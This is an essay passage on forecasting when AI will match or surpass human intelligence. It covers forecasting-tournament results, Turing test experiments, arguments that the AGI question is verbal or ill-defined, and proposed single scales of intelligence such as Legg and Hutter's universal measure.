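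Knowing a subject well seems to help forecasters less than people expect. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that Tetlock began studying this in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules that extended past trends beat both. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. Tetlock's experts were not engineers, so AI researchers may do better at forecasting AI, but their technical knowledge alone is no reason to assume so.

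AI systems have recently become good forecasters too, and in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting contest, for the first time. But every stage after the first in a decomposition is a conditional question, and AI systems have been weaker on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before that win, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People rarely get to practise conditional questions either, because nobody can score an answer to "if A happens, will B?" unless A happens.

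### How careful forecasters have done on AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over four months. They worked partly in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If careful deliberation leads to good AI forecasts, the tournament's AI forecasts should have been good.

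The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. In four of the results, AI reached a level that forecasters had thought unlikely. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of understanding long texts.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
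|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts. The four failures are related, because much the same advances in language models lie behind all four outcomes, and anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to miss them all. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the actual amount.

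Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result suggests that careful reasoning doesn't easily improve on extending a trend.

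LEAP's panelists made the same kind of error three years later. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 almost five years early.

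The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon have held up a little better. The model METR added in May 2026 had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and less than half an hour below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months to go. One more advance of ordinary size would exceed all three medians.

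Results from later in 2026 also mostly show forecasters underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 97% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but he also counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. He reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% at the end of 2025, while the institute reports 33%. His figure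 would make the experts' error larger.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, had a similar experience. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later.

Todd suggests two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. A forecaster with the clearest possible definition of AGI could still make both mistakes.

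### From a benchmark to AGI

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also have set their dates for AGI too late, which is a reason to take earlier dates seriously. But someone could badly underestimate progress in mathematics and still be about right on when machines will be able to do every job. Companies can train their systems on problems much like those in a benchmark, whereas no test covers everything people do at work. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic growth or employment.

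There is also no way to check who is good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, and that skill at short-term questions may not carry over. In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term views were all close to zero, though those views were about existential risk, not AGI dates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not favour any particular view of the risks by 2100, so readers can't settle the disagreement over those risks by trusting whoever did best on the 38 short-term questions.

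The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030, including one about AGI that a single philosopher will judge. Superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by then and domain experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. If the philosopher says yes, the experts will have given the right answer nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A no would hardly distinguish the two groups, since the superforecasters gave that answer 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

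## Is there a fact about whether machines surpass human intelligence?

The philosopher who will judge in 2030 whether AGI exists could know everything the machines of that year can do and still be unsure what to answer. On one view, there would be nothing left to find out, and the philosopher would only have to decide whether to call those machines "AGI". If that is right, when machines surpass human intelligence depends partly on how people choose to use words, so AI research alone can't settle it.

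### Turing's replacement question

This view goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked "Can machines think?" but refused to start by defining "machine" and "think". If the meanings of those words depended on common usage, he wrote, we would answer the question with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

Turing replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to pass for her, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He thought this new question was fairly precise, and he called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In most later versions, the interrogator simply decides which of two hidden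 players is human.

Turing did not claim that "Can machines think?" meant the same thing as asking whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person that it played badly. He also wrote that nobody could abandon the original question altogether, since people would disagree about whether his was a suitable replacement.

Turing's imitation game is a poor replacement for a question about *surpassing* people, because a machine gains nothing in it by being better than a human. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. A machine that added instantly and correctly would reveal that it was not human.

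### Two forecasts, one of them about words

Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prediction is separate from the test itself, although people often treat its figures as the pass mark. Turing also predicted that by then educated people would have changed their use of words so much that someone could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

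The first prediction came true about 25 years late. In 2000, no program could play well enough, although an ordinary home computer had far more than 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage on its hard disk. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real humans. They used a simpler version of the test, in which the interrogator talked to one player at a time.

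Jones and Bergen's later experiments, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), used three players, as Turing had. They told some models to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine player | Time limit | How often interrogators picked the real human |
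|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 83% |

Turing had forecast that interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without a persona, although interrogators still identified it more often than not. ELIZA missed it by only seven points in the five-minute games, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. So 70% is not a demanding threshold with interrogators like these.

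Turing was much further off on storage. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also did well with a persona, consists of 405 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he had in mind.

The result may also hold outside American English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail against Finnish speakers, partly because its training data contained much less Finnish than English. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen call this a pass because it doesn't differ significantly from chance. But with so few games, judges who can pick the human about two-thirds of the time could also have produced this result.

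Turing's second prediction has not come true. People casually say that a slow computer is "thinking", but anyone who seriously claims that language models think can still expect an argument. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, Ball treats such claims from Silicon Valley as a sign of gullibility and reports that the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor dismissed AGI as meaningless too.

Machines now do well at the game, yet people still argue about the question it was meant to replace. They may disagree only about the word, but they may also disagree about what the machines can do, because the game leaves much of that unknown. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, and mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Bergen told PsyPost that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to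 be more human than actual humans*). Someone who accepts these results can therefore still have factual doubts about whether the same models could do most human jobs.

### Submarines that swim

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed Turing's original question in a 1984 conference talk, *The threats to computing science*, calling it "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He gave no argument for this, and the talk was mainly about other things. He returned to the problem of using old words for new things in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, where he said that people plan for the future in "yesterday's vocabulary", which doesn't quite fit because the future differs from the past.

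Someone who knows how fast a submarine travels, how deep it goes and what drives it can still ask whether it *really* swims, but another measurement wouldn't answer the question. English speakers say that submarines don't swim, while Russian has a common verb that covers both fish and ships, even though speakers of both languages can agree on all the facts about submarines.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a fuller version of the argument in the 1990s. He compared asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether aeroplanes or people fly. An Olympic long jumper covers perhaps a tenth of the distance that a champion chicken does, and measuring the jump more carefully won't show whether the jumper flew. In Chomsky's view, people have to decide whether to stretch the word "fly" that far, just as they have to decide whether to stretch "think" to cover computers.

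Dijkstra and Chomsky claim only that once the facts about what machines can do are settled, whether to apply the old word is a matter of choice. They don't deny that there are such facts, or that machines can do remarkable things.

This argument still leaves forecasters with questions of fact about AGI. Whether a machine will beat the typical accountant at accounting by 2035 is one, just as a submarine can cross a bay faster than any human swimmer whatever verb we use for it. When someone asks about "intelligence" without saying which abilities count, the answer also depends on how the word is used. The argument takes the facts as settled, but forecasters are still trying to predict them.

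The comparison also assumes that what a thinking machine does and how it works are all there is to know about it. Someone who asks whether machines think may want to know whether they have experiences, and many philosophers believe that this question has a true answer, which a full description of the machinery might not settle. This is less of a problem for the surveys' definitions of AGI, which cover only the work a machine can do.

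### An argument that the question is not well defined

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, go further than Dijkstra and Chomsky. They distinguish between *simulating* human abilities, which means imitating them with some limited success, and *emulating* them, which means matching or exceeding them. Engineers can measure how well a machine simulates a person. Whether it emulates one, they argue, is not a well-defined question. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

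1. To emulate human intelligence, a machine must match or exceed human abilities in full, not just for the length of a test.
2. Nobody can state exactly what those abilities are.
3. Even if someone could, no finite number of tests would prove that a machine had them.
4. So the question of whether machines emulate human intelligence is useless.

The second step rests partly on mathematical logic. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued from related results that people can see the truth of some statements that a given machine can't prove. Most logicians reject their argument because it assumes that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know this. Maguire and colleagues need only the weaker claim that people might have an ability, such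 as mathematical intuition, that nobody can write down as rules. If so, nobody could check whether a machine has it.

They support the third step with a short proof. An examiner tests a sealed box that is supposed to determine whether any given number is prime. The examiner tries a million numbers, gets the right answer every time and certifies the box. A second box gives the same answers as the first, except that it is wrong about one number the examiner never tried. The same test would lead the examiner to certify this box too, mistakenly. An examiner who avoids this mistake by never certifying anything will be wrong about a box that works perfectly. The same reasoning applies to any ability that consists of giving correct yes-or-no answers to an unlimited range of questions.

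The proof is sound, but the conclusion in the fourth step doesn't follow from it. The examiner is wrong about the second box, which is possible only if there is a fact about whether the box works. The proof shows that no amount of testing can make anyone certain of that fact. It applies equally to a pocket calculator and to a child who has learned to add, yet nobody concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether the child can add. Forecasters don't need certainty, and Maguire and colleagues themselves accept that a good exam can justify high confidence in a student and that people recognise intelligence in one another quickly and reliably.

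The second step is a better objection, but it applies only to the very broad idea of matching *all* human abilities. Maguire and colleagues accept much narrower questions, such as whether machines can translate better than the average bilingual person and how soon machines will replace truck drivers. They reject the question of whether machines can translate better than humans, because humans as a group set the standard for a correct translation.

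By this rule, the survey questions that compare machines with a typical human or a 90th-percentile professional seem acceptable. Extending the question about truck drivers to every other occupation gives something very close to full automation of labour. Yet the paper concludes that the idea of machines superseding human labour is meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with its own example.

Maguire and colleagues' treatment of chess is similarly puzzling. They agree that programs play better than any human, but they say it is not well defined whether machines are as good at chess as humans are. They reason that because people keep building stronger programs, humanity must know more about the game than any one program does. The same reasoning would imply that humanity can lift more than any crane, because people can always build a bigger one.

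They also cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that beat AlphaGo, an earlier champion at the board game Go, by 100 games to 0. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its designers knew how to build a better learner, which isn't the same as knowing more about Go.

### Answering "never"

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject forecasts of AGI for a different reason. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, in which vast numbers of parts interact and the whole is very hard to predict. No existing mathematics can model such systems well enough to reproduce their behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith think none ever will. They conclude that machines will never match human intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

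One objection is that people often build things they can't model. Nobody designed the world economy from equations, and researchers train language models without understanding most of what happens inside them. A machine might also reach the same abilities by another route, as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained model is still a mathematical model, that it works only as long as new situations resemble its training data, and that people constantly create situations that don't. Researchers can test how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations, and better performance would weaken the case for "never".

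Landgrebe and Smith are therefore taking part in the debate that Maguire and colleagues want to end. Their answer to the question is "never", and a single machine that could do everything people can would prove it wrong. Maguire and colleagues list "Is human-level language translation beyond machines?" among the questions that are not well defined. If they are right, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is no better than a forecast of 2029. Both works can be read as support for scepticism about AGI, but their claims conflict.

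The difference also matters for surveys. Landgrebe and Smith could honestly answer "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but none of the answers would fit someone who agreed with Maguire and colleagues about the question.

### Banning the disputed word

In the 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to test whether a dispute is only about words. He suggests banning the disputed term and asking the two sides to restate their disagreement without it. If they can still find a disagreement that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not merely verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

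Suppose Marta says AGI will exist by the end of 2030 and Ivo says it won't. They are then barred from using the terms "AGI", "human-level" and "general intelligence", because a synonym would raise the same problem. For each of several tasks, they give the probability that a company will sell a system that can do it by the end of 2030. The table gives Marta's answers and two possible sets of answers from Ivo.

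| What the system can do | Marta | Ivo, first case | Ivo, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do 90% of the tasks in each of 200 listed office jobs | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Keep a small firm's accounts for a year without anyone correcting them | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| Rewire an old house | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first case, the dispute is only about what "AGI" means. Marta calls a system AGI if it can do office work, while Ivo thinks it must also be able to do physical work. They expect machines with the same abilities in the same year, but if a pollster asked them for the date of AGI, their answers might be decades apart.

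In the second case, both of them use "AGI" for a system that can do office work, and they would still disagree if they couldn't use the word. Further questions might show why. Perhaps Marta expects the methods companies use to train AI on problems with checkable answers to work for jobs whose results are hard to check, and Ivo doesn't. They disagree about how the world works, and what happens by 2031 should give at least one of them reason to reconsider.

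Real disputes often mix the two, and a shared definition may not separate them. The researchers in the Cybernews poll shared a definition of AGI but still gave conflicting answers. They may have disagreed about what current systems can do, or about how wide "a wide range" of intellectual tasks has to be. To find out, a pollster would have to drop that phrase too and ask about particular tasks.

Chalmers's test has limits. He allows that some words may be too basic to replace with plainer ones. Two people who disagree about whether a machine is conscious might run out of other words and still be disagreeing about a fact. If Ivo thinks that intelligence requires a kind of understanding that doesn't show in a machine's behavior, he and Marta can't use the table to tell whether their dispute is empty.

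A dispute that is only about a word can also have practical consequences. If a government has promised to regulate AI companies once AGI exists, Marta and Ivo may care a great deal about who defines "AGI", even if they agree on every row of the table. They would then be disagreeing about what the government should do, and better forecasts wouldn't help them much.

### Terms that began without definitions

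Another reply to people who call the AGI question meaningless is that scientists have often done good work with terms they couldn't define. Instrument makers were building useful thermometers more than a century before 1848, when Lord Kelvin defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, when nobody knew what genes were made of. Scientists may have needed to work with these terms before they could learn enough to define them exactly.

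Maguire and colleagues give another example, but it works against their conclusion. Computer science depends on the idea of an *effective method*, which is roughly a procedure a person could carry out by following rules step by step. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each gave an exact mathematical definition that seemed to capture this idea. Nobody has proved that either definition covers every effective method, because the original idea is informal. Turing later described the claim that they do as something between a theorem and a definition. Yet Maguire and colleagues say that the theory built on it has been "extraordinarily useful". So the lack of a formal definition of human intelligence isn't enough to make questions about it useless.

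But scientists have abandoned some undefined terms. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists dropped the idea when careful weighing produced evidence against it. Temperature lasted because different ways of measuring it mostly agreed. Mercury and alcohol thermometers put hot and cold things in the same order, even though their readings didn't match exactly, so it was reasonable to think that they were measuring the same thing. For the term "intelligence" to be justified in the same way, different tests would have to agree, at least roughly, on which machines are more intelligent and how they compare with people.

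## Can human and machine intelligence be put on one scale?

A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person and can do nothing else. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, uses this example in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, an April 2024 article about Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. The calculator would rank above people on an arithmetic test and below them on almost any other. Saying that machines will "surpass" people assumes that both can be ranked in one order, and it isn't obvious what that order is when the ranking depends this much on the test.

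### No ladder of minds

In the same article, Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, said that intelligence is "not a one-dimensional quantity". He argued that people, fish, insects and bacteria are all intelligent along different axes, and that an AI system would be one more dot in a space with many dimensions. He thought it would be "a silly question" to ask whether that dot is smarter or dumber than any other.

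Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a longer version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish on a lower rung than mammals. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, in which every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly says nobody has scientific evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels can remember for years where they buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

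A more recent philosophical version, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. On this view, general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". Anyone can average test scores into a single number, but it is hard to justify one way of averaging over another.

### Two agents and three tests

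Suppose a machine and a person take three tests, each marked out of 100. The machine scores 90 in mathematics, 70 in writing and 20 in remembering what it learned last week. The person scores 50, 60 and 80. To get a single score for each of them, an examiner gives every test a weight, multiplies and adds. The difference between the two totals is then:

> machine − person = 40 × (weight of mathematics) + 10 × (weight of writing) − 60 × (weight of memory)

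Whether this is positive depends on the weights. In the last column of the table, the machine's memory score is assumed to rise by five points a year while nothing else changes.

| Weights for mathematics, writing and memory | Machine now | Person now | When the machine takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 70 | 59 | Already ahead |
| One third each | 60 | 63 | In just over 2 years |
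| 20%, 30%, 50% | 49 | 68 | In just under 8 years |
| Every possible set of positive weights | Varies | Varies | In 12 years |

After 12 years the machine matches the person's score of 80 for memory and still leads on the other two tests, so no positive weights can put the person ahead. If the machine were even one point behind on memory, the person would win with weights of 98% for memory and 1% for each of the other tests. The machine's leads of 40 and 10 points would add 0.5 to its total, but the missing point would subtract 0.98. A machine therefore wins under all positive weights only if it does at least as well as the person on every test and better on at least one. It is then said to *dominate* the person.

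The claim that machines surpass humans at everything on this list is either true or false once someone has written the list and marked the tests. The claim that machines are more intelligent than humans also needs a weight for each item before it can be true or false, unless one side does at least as well on every item and better on some. In this example, two forecasters who expect the same machines could give dates 12 years apart, and the gap would be wider if memory improved more slowly.

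Totals also depend on how examiners mark the tests. If stricter marking cut the machine's lead in mathematics from 40 points to 10, the person would win even under the weights in the first row. Dominance doesn't have this problem because it depends only on who did better on each test.

Cho's question is silly for dots that are far apart in different directions, but the objection doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. A squirrel beats a person only if finding acorns counts for nearly everything, and few people would choose those weights. In the example, if mathematics and writing count equally, the machine is ahead whenever memory has less than about 29% of the total weight, so people who would give memory anywhere from 5% to 25% can agree that the machine is ahead without agreeing on an exact figure.

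### Everything, or nearly everything

AI Impacts' definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so there is no need to decide how much each task counts. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" gives each profession equal weight, because it depends on the number of professions.

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is somewhere in between. *A Definition of AGI* reports that it requires a system to think far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This comes close to answering the objection, since a machine that was far ahead in almost every domain would score higher than people under almost any weights. But "virtually" allows unspecified exceptions, which effectively get a weight of zero, and someone also has to decide which domains are of interest. Kelly criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single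 line from small animals to geniuses and beyond, but a definition by domains doesn't need that line.

Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is a prediction about what engineers will be able to build, and it could turn out to be false only if some comparisons between people and machines are meaningful. His reason is that every design involves trade-offs. Two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group can beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats the average person at every physical task.

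This is a good reason to expect dominance to come late, though software may escape some of the trade-offs. Making a crane that can also sew would make it a worse crane, but a program can use a calculator without getting worse at writing. In discussing Müller and Bostrom's survey, Bishop raised the issue of whether such a combination counts as one entity. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from CITP, a Princeton research centre, finds Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

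A list of human abilities may also be a strange standard for *general* intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general. They write that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good by human standards, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that people as a species are bad at chess.

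Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides seem to be describing different things, one an idealised brain and the other an actual one. Forecasters don't need to know who is right, because a machine can overtake people on a list of tasks whether or not human intelligence is general.

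Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill in gaps where humans are incapable. The first half of this definition again requires dominance, but over a shorter list of tasks, and they don't say who decides which tasks are important. They prefer to measure how fast a system learns new tasks, as does François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, and said human intelligence was "general" only in a limited sense. Measuring learning may well be an improvement, but it still requires weighting the tasks, because one system may learn mathematics quickly and music slowly, and another the reverse.

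### Why people's scores line up

Psychologists have long offered evidence that intelligence has a single scale. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the *general factor*, or *g*.

If this correlation were perfect, the choice of weights wouldn't affect the ranking. Suppose Ana scores 40 on all three tests, Ben 50 and Carla 60. Any positive weights put Carla first and Ana last. Real scores correlate imperfectly, but the stronger the correlation, the less the weights affect the ranking. So *g* is a partial answer to the objection for people, although the statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that *g* is a statistical artefact.

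The machine in the example, with 90, 70 and 20, doesn't fit into the ranking of Ana, Ben and Carla, because it beats Carla on two tests and loses to Ana on the third. The correlation among the three people's scores doesn't help place it, since *g* describes how people differ from one another. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head will probably do well on other tests too, but a calculator won't. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that correlations found among humans need not hold in other systems.

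Machines may have a general factor of their own. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies in which many abilities of AI systems were highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. That might justify ranking language models against each other, but it wouldn't justify ranking them against people, because the models' general factor could weight abilities differently from the human one.

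### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a score for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one.

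The score adds up the agent's performance in all environments:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
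- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If test-takers have to say what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test-takers who answer 10 get credit for choosing the simpler rule.

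Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it would pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. Deep Blue's low score matches the intuition that Kasparov, unlike Deep Blue, could cope with a change to the rules of chess.

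This is a serious reply to the objection because the weights come from a principle, Occam's razor, rather than from someone's choice of tests. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is also difficult to apply because, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, no program can compute K exactly for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on an approximation and noted that building a practical test is not straightforward. Forecasters therefore cannot look up a human score and use it as the threshold a machine must pass.

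A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore defined relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. If the machine's language had a one-bit command for chess, chess would get half of the maximum weight and Deep Blue would score as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the score, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

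In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015), the latter a co-inventor of the measure, showed that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the measure uses a suitable reference machine, this one environment can have 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With some other reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

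Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But ruling them out requires a definition of a natural machine, and they describe a 2010 attempt to find one as remarkable but unsuccessful. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. Universal intelligence therefore reduces the arbitrariness, but someone must still decree which computer to measure simplicity on, instead of how much mathematics should count compared with memory.

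Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that at some point act differently, one can describe an environment that rewards the first forever after that point and gives the second nothing. For example, a person who always answers "Tuesday" to some question will beat any machine that answers differently in an environment that rewards "Tuesday". So no machine could surpass people at literally everything, and the phrase "surpassing people at everything" is useful only when "everything" means a limited list of tasks.

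Even a perfect universal score might not matter much to forecasters. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better on Earth than Hutter's universal agent because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's driving system, for example, would drive a car better than the universal agent, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to roads.

### Ten domains at 10% each

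*A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as its standard and bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how scores on mental tests correlate. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels: *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

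Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a grader might ask the system to summarise the ending of a story from the day before. The team published scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
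|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

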